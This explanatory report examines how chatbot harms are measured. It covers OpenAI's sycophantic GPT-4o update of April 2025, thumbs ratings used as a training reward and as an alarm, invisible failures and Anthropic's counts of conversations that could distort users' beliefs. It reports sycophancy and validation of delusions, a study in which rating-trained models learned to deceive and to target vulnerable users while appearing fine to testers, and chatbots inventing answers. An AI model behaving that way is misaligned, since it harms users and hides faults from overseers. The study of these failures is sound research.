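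Waymo told NHTSA about this crash the same day and filed the crash report that federal rules require, so nobody had to search through bus footage to find it. NHTSA opened an inquiry five days later.

Waymo said that its car hit the girl at under 6 mph, and that its peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference is important because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. The claim is also plausible. With steady braking at 6.8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.7 m, while slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.4 m. The modelled human would therefore have started braking 2.3 m later than the Waymo car, a delay of only 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

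However, this calculation also starts the human at 17 mph, so it doesn't account for a driver slowing down beforehand. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution, given that it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A human driver who had already slowed to 12 mph because of these conditions would have hit the girl at only about 2 mph, even with the extra 0.3-second delay.

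The crash also weakens Waymo's argument that working sensors make it much less dangerous to pass a school bus. In Santa Monica, the car's sensors detected the girl and it braked quickly, but she had come from behind another vehicle and there was too little room to stop. A child crossing in front of a bus can appear just as suddenly. At the same rate of braking, a car needs about 0.4 m to stop from 5 mph and more than 4 m from 17 mph. Some of the Austin videos show Waymo cars accelerating past the buses, so a useful count of violations would include each car's speed and whether any children were nearby.

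## Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded failures that no near-crash measure would have caught. A chatbot conversation usually has no witness except the user, whose quickest way to report a failure is to click the thumbs-down button under the answer. Companies also use these thumbs ratings to compare versions of a chatbot and to train new ones. OpenAI did both with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and the ratings were misleading in both uses.

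OpenAI released the update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### The checks before release

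OpenAI put each candidate update through several kinds of check. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. In "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as it should. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the candidate to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used ChatGPT.

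The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The table combines the two accounts.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
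| Expert testing | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily |

None of the numerical checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The gap was avoidable, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

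The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the candidate model was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if employees shared the warnings on Slack but no one included them in a formal test report.

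OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the model, citing positive signals from users in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had some reason to release it, since the testers' objections were subjective and it builds the product for its users. But the testers were the only people looking for problems that nobody had listed in advance, because offline evaluations cover only what their designers thought to test and thumbs ratings record only whether a user was pleased. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered overruling the vibe checks OpenAI's biggest mistake.

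### How the flattery came to light

Users began complaining almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

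OpenAI doesn't say whether thumbs ratings fell during those days. The known negative feedback was public complaints. Unlike a rating, a complaint explains what is wrong, and a few can be enough to reveal a problem. An average rating gives a user who noticed the fault no more weight than one who didn't, but anyone who reads a transcript in which ChatGPT calls an ordinary person a genius can see the fault, however many other users were satisfied.

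OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got a wave of emails from delighted users. These users felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. They would presumably have clicked thumbs-up, but the experiences they described worried OpenAI's managers.

The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. This points to a weakness in A/B tests, which compare a candidate with an existing version. If each update flatters slightly more than the last and users like it slightly better, every update passes its test while the flattery builds up.

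### Ratings as a training reward

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and reward signals score each one on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

A new signal changes the balance between the existing ones. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

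(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × predicted rating,

where *w* is the weight on thumbs ratings. A user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer has a main score of 0.8 and a predicted rating of 0.4, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.29, so a modest change in the recipe can reverse which kind of answer the training favours.

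OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward signal, but it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

The ratings' share of the blame is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its published assessment, which it called early, OpenAI blamed several changes and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the prompt, which supposedly told the model to "try to match the user's vibe".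 OpenAI says that its Sunday-night change to the prompt reduced much of the damage, but that doesn't establish the cause, because a new instruction can also suppress behavior that came from training.

Five months earlier, Williams and Carroll (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this use of ratings was risky. They trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to read than simulated ones, but a company would struggle to catch a model that did this, because testers who weren't vulnerable would see nothing wrong, and neither would most people in an A/B test.

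### The same ratings as an alarm

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings to train the model to give answers that users liked, then used ratings again to check the result. A check is most useful when it doesn't share the faults of what it checks. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and this would look like an improvement when ratings are used as the check. The other measures in the A/B test had much the same weakness, since people may also choose the more flattering of two answers and return more often to a chatbot that praises them.

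Average ratings would be a poor way to detect rare harm even if every affected user objected. Suppose users give a thumbs-up in 80% of rated conversations, and an update then makes 1% of rated conversations harmful. If every user in that 1% clicks thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up rate falls by 0.8 points. But if the update also raises the rate from 80% to 82% in all the other conversations, the overall rate rises to 81.2%, and the harmful update scores higher than the version it replaced.

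Detecting the 0.8-point fall on its own would take about 40,000 ratings for each version, at the usual statistical standards. Users rate few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports ratings on about 0.6% of turns in a Google coding assistant. At that rate, each version would have to give nearly seven million answers to collect enough ratings. ChatGPT is large enough for that, but many chatbots aren't.

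OpenAI could have learned more by breaking the ratings down. In the example, a company that looked separately at conversations about business plans or mental health might find a group whose ratings had collapsed. This works only if the users in that group are unhappy, and users who are being flattered may not be.

The ratings also appear to have failed the third test of a surrogate, because improving them did not reduce harm. Ratings were favourable, but the model became more likely to encourage impulsive acts and reinforce negative emotions, which OpenAI describes as a safety concern. The evidence is weaker than in the heart-drug trial, where investigators counted deaths, because nobody counted the harm from the April update. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health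 crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these can't be attributed to an update that lasted a few days.

Later events suggest that a safer model can also be less popular, at least with some users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. This evidence concerns complaints and usage instead of thumbs ratings.

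### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its chatbot Claude, compared users' ratings with the content of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them. The researchers used a language model to pick out conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's theory that the neighbours were spying on them, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

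They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user stating a new false belief or saying they had sent the message. The table compares each group's thumbs-up rate with the 79.8% baseline.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Values | Above baseline | Below baseline |
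| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

In the first column of results, the riskier conversations were rated better than average, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings as an alarm. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people who discuss relationships rate more generously than people who write code.

The low ratings in the second column partly result from the method, so they are less reassuring than they seem as evidence that people mark a conversation down once advice has gone wrong. The researchers could recognise a distorted action or value mainly when the user expressed regret in the same conversation, for example by saying "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. Someone who sent the message, lost a friend and never told Claude wouldn't appear in this group. The result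 for values needs particular caution, because the researchers found no evidence of value distortion that had actually happened in their main sample of 1.5 million conversations.

False beliefs are the hardest harm to detect from ratings. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot helped them see the truth, so they have no reason to complain. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. Asking for ratings later would help detect messages that users come to regret, but not false beliefs they still hold.

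The study's data show that any dislike of the distortion was too weak to pull ratings below average, but they don't show that users like distortion as such. A user may give a long conversation about a divorce a thumbs-up for its warmth, and might have rated a more careful version just as highly. The researchers couldn't compare the two because nobody had seen the more careful version.

In the same records, the monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also grew. Much of the rise in ratings may be genuine, since the models became more capable and more people with personal problems may have started rating. But a manager who followed only the thumbs-up rate would have seen nearly a year of improvement and no reason to look further.

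Companies can train on human preferences without passing on all of this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model, which scores answers during training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. On 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often the answers were distorted. The model was therefore less biased than raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

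### What a thumbs-down reveals

OpenAI still finds the ratings useful, and wrote in its account of the April failure that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Thumbs-down ratings may produce few false alarms and still miss most of the serious cases, because users don't report failures they don't notice. Similarly, an automated car won't log a near-crash with a pedestrian it doesn't detect.

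Some errors are easy for users to detect. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), students learning English rated an AI system's comments on their essays. Of 588 ratings, 92% were likes. In every written complaint, the student said either that a comment was wrong or that the system had highlighted the wrong text. Students can often judge both by looking at their own sentence. Code that doesn't run and a summary in the wrong language are also easy to detect. A wrong dose of medicine is harder to detect, because the user asked without knowing the right one. Flattery is harder still, since the user would have to doubt a compliment.

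Raters are also an unusual group. Of the 259 students who gave ratings, 188 did so only once, while the ten heaviest users gave a median of 18.5 each. People also tend to rate when they feel strongly. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) found that 5,000 ratings of an assistant for practical tasks clustered at one and five stars. Users who finished a task gave 4.17 on average, compared with 3.05 from users who never started one. A rating therefore partly measures whether users got what they wanted. That is useful to know, but users who want a delusion confirmed may also give a high rating when a chatbot confirms it.

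Even users who recognise a dangerous answer may not click thumbs-down. In a user study, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. When a flag was added beside the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A separate, clearly labelled route for reporting harm might solve this, but the company would then have to count those reports along with the ratings.

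A thumbs-down is probably most useful for finding conversations worth reading. When a Claude user clicks either thumb, Anthropic receives the full text of the conversation without the user's name, so its staff can investigate what went wrong. Sharing the full text may discourage people from rating their most private conversations, which often have the greatest potential for harm.

### What companies changed

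After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and proposed an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. These changes add checks that don't depend on users' approval. Their value will depend on whether OpenAI acts on testers' doubts when the metrics look good, since it released the April update despite such doubts.

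In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in the training reward. This should help with flattery that pleases people at first and irritates them later. It would do less for the people in Anthropic's data who adopted false beliefs and remained satisfied. OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings in training.

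ZenML, a software firm, describes an OpenAI system that combines thumbs ratings with support tickets, sales calls, user interviews and social media posts. This could help OpenAI find written complaints sooner, but nearly all of these sources still depend on someone noticing a problem and mentioning it.

Anthropic also measured sycophancy directly in a later study of people seeking guidance from Claude. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. It then wrote training examples based on the situations in which Claude flattered people most. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6. Unlike a thumbs rating, this measure can get worse when users are pleased. But it counts sycophantic behaviour, not the resulting harm, so Anthropic can't use it to tell how many people the lower rate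 protected.

Other developers measure what users do instead of relying on ratings. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of Asta, an AI tool for searching scientific literature, rated fewer than 2% of its reports. Asta's team chose clicks on links as its measure of success, partly because people who clicked links were more likely to return than people who gave a thumbs-up. Returning is reasonable evidence that a literature search tool was useful, but it is much weaker evidence for a chatbot that people confide in, since the users who tested OpenAI's sycophantic update also came back more often.

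## Abandoned sessions and silent failures

Users who never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may still show that an answer disappointed them, for example by asking again, complaining or closing the window. When a company infers dissatisfaction from such behaviour, it is using implicit feedback. The main advantage is that the company can look for these signs in every conversation without asking users to do anything extra.

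### Reading dissatisfaction from messages

The Google coding assistant whose users rated only 0.6% of turns allows a direct comparison. *Reading Between the Lines* covers nine weeks of its logs, with about 6,300 conversations from 372 Google developers. A language model graded the tone of each developer message from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the grade as a judgment of the answer just before it. A developer's first message has no answer before it, so the method works only if the developer writes at least twice, which happened in about two-thirds of the conversations.

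The method graded about 75% of all messages neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive. Neutral grades carried little information, so the method gave a usable signal for 8% of messages, 13 times as many as the thumbs ratings covered.

Two of the researchers checked the software's accuracy by judging 50 messages from each category with the surrounding conversation in view. The software's label matched theirs in 75% of cases overall and in 85% of negative ones. Its mistakes on neutral messages could matter most because neutral messages are so common. If a quarter of the messages it labeled neutral really expressed approval or annoyance, they would make up about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as it flagged.

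The reviewers were also judging text, and a developer's tone may be easy to judge without showing whether the developer was satisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Software had to identify the messages that users wrote just after such an answer. These messages made up 17.8% of the total. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that were correct, averaged over strict and loose thresholds, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

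The best model scored 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with no special training for the task, scored about 26% when given only the user's message. When it was also given the answer the user was replying to, its score fell to about 20%, barely better than guessing. One reason may be that it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as annoyance. In one case, it flagged a user who had no complaint and had only sent a line of code.

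### The behaviours that companies look for

Tone is only one possible sign. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for users who rephrased a request, pointed out or corrected an error, or asked for missing information. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that also looks for repetition, drifting topics and abandoned sessions, then tries to trace the cause. Its published results cover only synthetic conversations, which can't show how often real users behave this way. Each of the main signs also has an innocent explanation.

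| Behaviour | Possible failure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The answer missed the point | The user is experimenting with prompts |
| Complaint or correction | The answer was wrong | The user is mistaken |
| Repetition | The chatbot ignored the request | The user wants another version |
| Abrupt change of topic | The user gave up | The first question is settled |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user got what they came for |

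Students often experiment with ChatGPT. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a year of messages from 36 undergraduates and describes rephrasing, adding context and restarting as part of how students learn to use the tool.

Software can also miss the signs. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every turn of a conversation, it found only 36% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback. About four in ten of the messages it labeled as feedback weren't. Newer models may well do better, but judging by GPT-5.1's scores, part of the difficulty probably lies in the messages themselves.

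Even correctly identified feedback can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants liked genuine answers best but were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A company that tunes its chatbot to reduce signs of dissatisfaction could therefore end up with one that invents answers instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

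### Failures without a complaint

All of these methods depend on the user reacting. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that nobody reacts to. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymised logs. Potts and Sudhof removed non-English conversations, immediate refusals, and explicit or adversarial requests, then randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

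AI models did the labelling, partly because checking a single conversation can require knowledge of a programming language or an obscure television series. First, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI". Opus 4.6 then used a short summary of those tags, without the conversation itself, to classify whether the chatbot had failed and, if so, whether the failure was visible (the user noticed and reacted), invisible (the user gave no overt sign) or mixed.

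Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations and labelled 7,632 of them visible (12%), 49,368 invisible (79%) and 5,557 mixed (9%). Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company relying on overt signs would catch just 12% of failures. But users also react to something in mixed conversations, so a company that read every complaint would have reason to look at 21% of the failed conversations.

Opus also sorted the failures into eight types, and could give one conversation several.

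| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops replying although the goal is unmet |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot plausibly answers a different question and nobody objects |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections |
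| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Partial recovery | The user or the chatbot spots a problem but the repair is incomplete |
| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet and no other type explains why |

The walkaway, silent mismatch and confidence trap each appeared in more conversations than visible failure did, and the walkaway was the most common. Only ten conversations were mystery failures. The confidence trap is the most worrying for safety because the user may act on the false statement.

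### How far the labels can be trusted

To test the labels, Potts and Sudhof compared those from Opus 4.6 with those from GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. The table shows how often the two models agreed, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means the models agreed no more often than by chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

| What the models read | Whether and how it failed | All types | Walkaway |
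|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of tags | 94% (0.84) | 94% (0.81) | 91% (0.81) |
| Summary and conversation | 91% (0.77) | 90% (0.68) | 79% (0.59) |
| Conversation only | 86% (0.62) | 84% (0.52) | 49% (0.16) |

Potts and Sudhof chose the first method because it gave the highest agreement. But agreement fell when the models could also read the conversation, even though they had more evidence. High agreement therefore mainly shows that two models draw similar conclusions from the same summary. If the tags are wrong, both models will be wrong, and the models agreed only moderately on some important tags (kappa was 0.49 for factual errors). When the models read only the conversations, they disagreed about half the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway.

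The comparison also doesn't measure whether people would agree with either model. Potts and Sudhof read conversations themselves to develop the types, but their agreement figures compare one model with another. They argue that Opus 4.6 can judge these conversations reliably because it is much more capable than the 2023 and 2024 models in them. That is reasonable for spotting false statements, but a more capable model can't necessarily identify what a silent user wanted.

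### What one-turn conversations can show

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. Nearly any failure in these conversations counts as invisible because the user sent no later message that could contain an objection. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how many invisible failures came from one-turn conversations. If visible and mixed failures all occurred in longer conversations and made up half of the failures there, those conversations had about 13,000 of the roughly 49,000 invisible failures, and one-turn conversations had the other 36,000. Applying the 41.7% failure rate from a smaller sample of one-turn conversations gives about 26,000 instead. By either estimate, at least half of the invisible failures occurred in conversations where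 the user had no later turn in which to reveal them.

The walkaway label has a similar weakness. It is defined by the absence of a signal, so Opus must infer from an unsatisfactory last answer that the user left without what they needed. The problem also affects longer conversations, more than 65% of which still received the label.

Potts and Sudhof also checked whether newer models fail less. They took 2,000 one-turn prompts from WildChat and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 write new answers. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. The judges included three of the models under test, which may have made the newer models' failure rate look lower than it was.

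The vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as evidence that the pattern persists as models improve. The design almost guaranteed that result, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could complain about them. The re-run is useful evidence of how often newer models give poor answers, but not of how often people notice.

In this research, a failure is a poor answer, a much broader category than harm. A wrong dose of medicine and a story that leaves out a character the user asked for can both be silent mismatches or confidence traps, and nobody tracked what happened to the users afterwards. The 79% figure therefore does not measure the share of harm that goes unnoticed. Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, a company in this business, and recommend their failure types as a tool for monitoring AI products. They have published their code and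 data, so others can repeat the analysis with human judges.

### Whose failures are visible

The 50% figure for longer conversations is harder to dismiss, because those users had a chance to object, though some were more likely to do so than others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 27,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat by how skilfully the user worked with the chatbot. Failures occurred in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled. But 59% of the failures in the most skilled users' conversations were visible, compared with only 12% for the least skilled.

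A company that counted complaints would therefore hear mostly from skilled users. Skilled users also brought harder tasks, which may explain some of their extra failures. Part of the contrast also comes from how users were labeled. The model that rated skill counted passive acceptance of an answer as a sign of low skill, so users who objected were more likely to be rated as skilled.

Unusual traffic can easily distort these counts. In the same data, 22% of the sample came from one image-generation prompt that had gone viral in 2023 and one bot that somebody was apparently running through the free service. The bot accounted for most of a sharp rise in unskilled "users" in 2025. Potts and Sudhof removed both from their main analysis, but an operator who didn't notice them could have mistaken a change in traffic for a change in how people use the chatbot.

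### Leaving because the question was answered

Web-search companies faced the problem of silent users much earlier. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the industry at first took an abandoned search as a sign of dissatisfaction. That signal became less reliable as search engines began to show answers on the results page, because someone who searches for the weather in New York and sees the forecast has no reason to click.

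Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* and tried to estimate how common it was. They sampled Google searches from the United States, Japan and China that the user hadn't followed with a click or another search within 24 hours, then judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the US, they judged that such a page could have answered 55% of abandoned searches on phones and 32% of those on computers. The lowest figure was 19%, for computers in Japan.

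These are upper limits, because a page that could have answered the question may not have done so. Li and colleagues looked at the pages Google had returned and judged that they clearly or possibly met the need in about 70% of the promising phone searches and 56% of those on computers. They had to guess what each user wanted, but they concluded from the results that a search engine shouldn't treat every abandoned search as a failure.

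Good abandonment is probably more common with chatbots, because they are designed to answer nearly everything in the chat window. This makes leaving a weak signal, even if dissatisfied users leave slightly more often. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and that 70% of users leave after a good answer and 80% after a bad one. Of the 710 users who leave, 80 (11%) had a bad answer, compared with 10% of all users, so the company learns almost nothing about an answer's quality from the fact that the user left.

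Data from after the session would be more informative. A user who returns an hour later with the same question probably didn't get a good answer the first time. A company could also ask a random sample of departing users whether they got what they needed, and use the replies to estimate how often users leave without it. Neither method would identify users who left satisfied with a false answer.

### Why dissatisfied users stay silent

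Some users know an answer is bad but don't tell the chatbot. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research, while the other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience of such tasks.

The experienced users often rephrased their request at first, sometimes, one said, out of laziness. If that failed, they restarted the conversation, tried another company's chatbot or finished the work themselves. Several said it was hard to explain what was wrong with an answer. One gave up if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. A user who switched to a competitor would appear in the first company's log as an ordinary departure.

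Several of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback, and some pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked them for any. This group used chatbots for medical help as well as for clothing recommendations and factual questions. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that the users who give the least feedback may also be poorly placed to spot a dangerous answer.

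Whether users report problems also depends on the product's design. Sharma and colleagues built a version of the chat interface with features that helped users explain problems, and had 20 people do one task with it and another with the ordinary ChatGPT interface. People gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the new version. A company that made a similar change might see complaints rise while its answers stayed the same, so complaint rates from before and after wouldn't be comparable.

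The user has even less chance to react when an AI agent works through many steps alone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an agent can carry an unnoticed error into later actions without showing the user the problem. But agents leave records that a plain conversation doesn't. Amazon's TRACE system, for example, counts failed tool calls as signs of trouble, and those appear in the log whether or not the user is watching.

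### When the long session is the warning

Long conversations may be a better warning sign than early exits, which may often be harmless. In Google's logs, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Developers who aren't getting what they need may keep trying, and *Reading Between the Lines* suggests using conversation length as a sign of this struggle.

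Exposure explains some of the difference. About 8% of the messages the software could grade were negative. If every follow-up message had that chance, a ten-turn conversation would contain at least one negative message just over half the time, and a four-turn conversation less than a quarter of the time. Longer conversations would therefore look worse even if their individual messages were no more likely to be negative. A fairer comparison would use the rate of negative messages per turn.

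The more serious concern is a user who stays because they think the conversation is going well. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions, without specifying how long. OpenAI also said it treats whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, but more people had come back daily when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update.

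Some evidence links heavy use to harm. OpenAI describes a randomised trial, run by the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to the MIT Media Lab, conversations about impersonal subjects tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, with moderate use, also with less dependence and less problematic use.

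A company that looked only at long, emotional conversations could therefore miss people who become dependent while using the chatbot for everyday tasks. But the trial couldn't establish that the amount of use caused these outcomes, and people who are already lonely or dependent may choose to talk longer. Heavy use over four weeks also doesn't imply long sessions, since a person can have twenty short conversations a day.

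Any limit on session length would need a baseline for the kind of task. The undergraduates Ammari and colleagues studied had sessions averaging 13 minutes, so an hour would be unusual for them, though perhaps not for a programmer. Length may be most useful for choosing which conversations to examine, since it can't distinguish three hours spent fixing code from three hours spent elaborating a delusion. A company that searched long sessions for signs of dissatisfaction would tend to find the programmer, who will probably rephrase and complain, and miss the deluded user, who may do neither.

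## Counting chatbot conversations that could lead to harm

A company can run a classifier over a large sample of chatbot conversations to estimate how many could lead to harm. This can catch cases that user feedback misses. For example, a deluded user may talk happily to a chatbot for three hours and never complain or click thumbs-down, even though the text shows the chatbot agreeing that the user's family is spying on them. This estimate is the closest signal chatbot companies have to a count of near-crashes, because it measures dangerous situations directly.

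### Rating 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who compared thumbs ratings with risky conversations, also counted conversations that could lead to harm. Their main sample was 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A model rated how far each conversation could push the user in each of these directions.

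| Level | Beliefs | Values | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude gives accurate information | Claude helps users work out their own values | Users make their own decisions |
| Mild | Claude lets a minor error pass | Users occasionally ask what Claude thinks is right | Users ask for advice on minor decisions |
| Moderate | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong | Users hand over some significant decisions |
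| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | Users leave moral judgement to Claude | Users hand over decisions in many areas of life |

For beliefs, the level also depends on how much is at stake, how often the pattern recurs and whether the user pushes back. Role play and task failures, such as wrong calculations, don't count. A miscalculated dose of medicine might therefore not count, even though the error could kill someone.

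A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded about 93% of the conversations because they were irrelevant, such as purely technical work, or because the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus chose the same level as the person in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure can hide large errors in the severe count, because a moderate case that Opus rated as severe still counts as within one level. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if Opus rated a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe count.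 In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion.

Anthropic reports severe potential to distort beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, values in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

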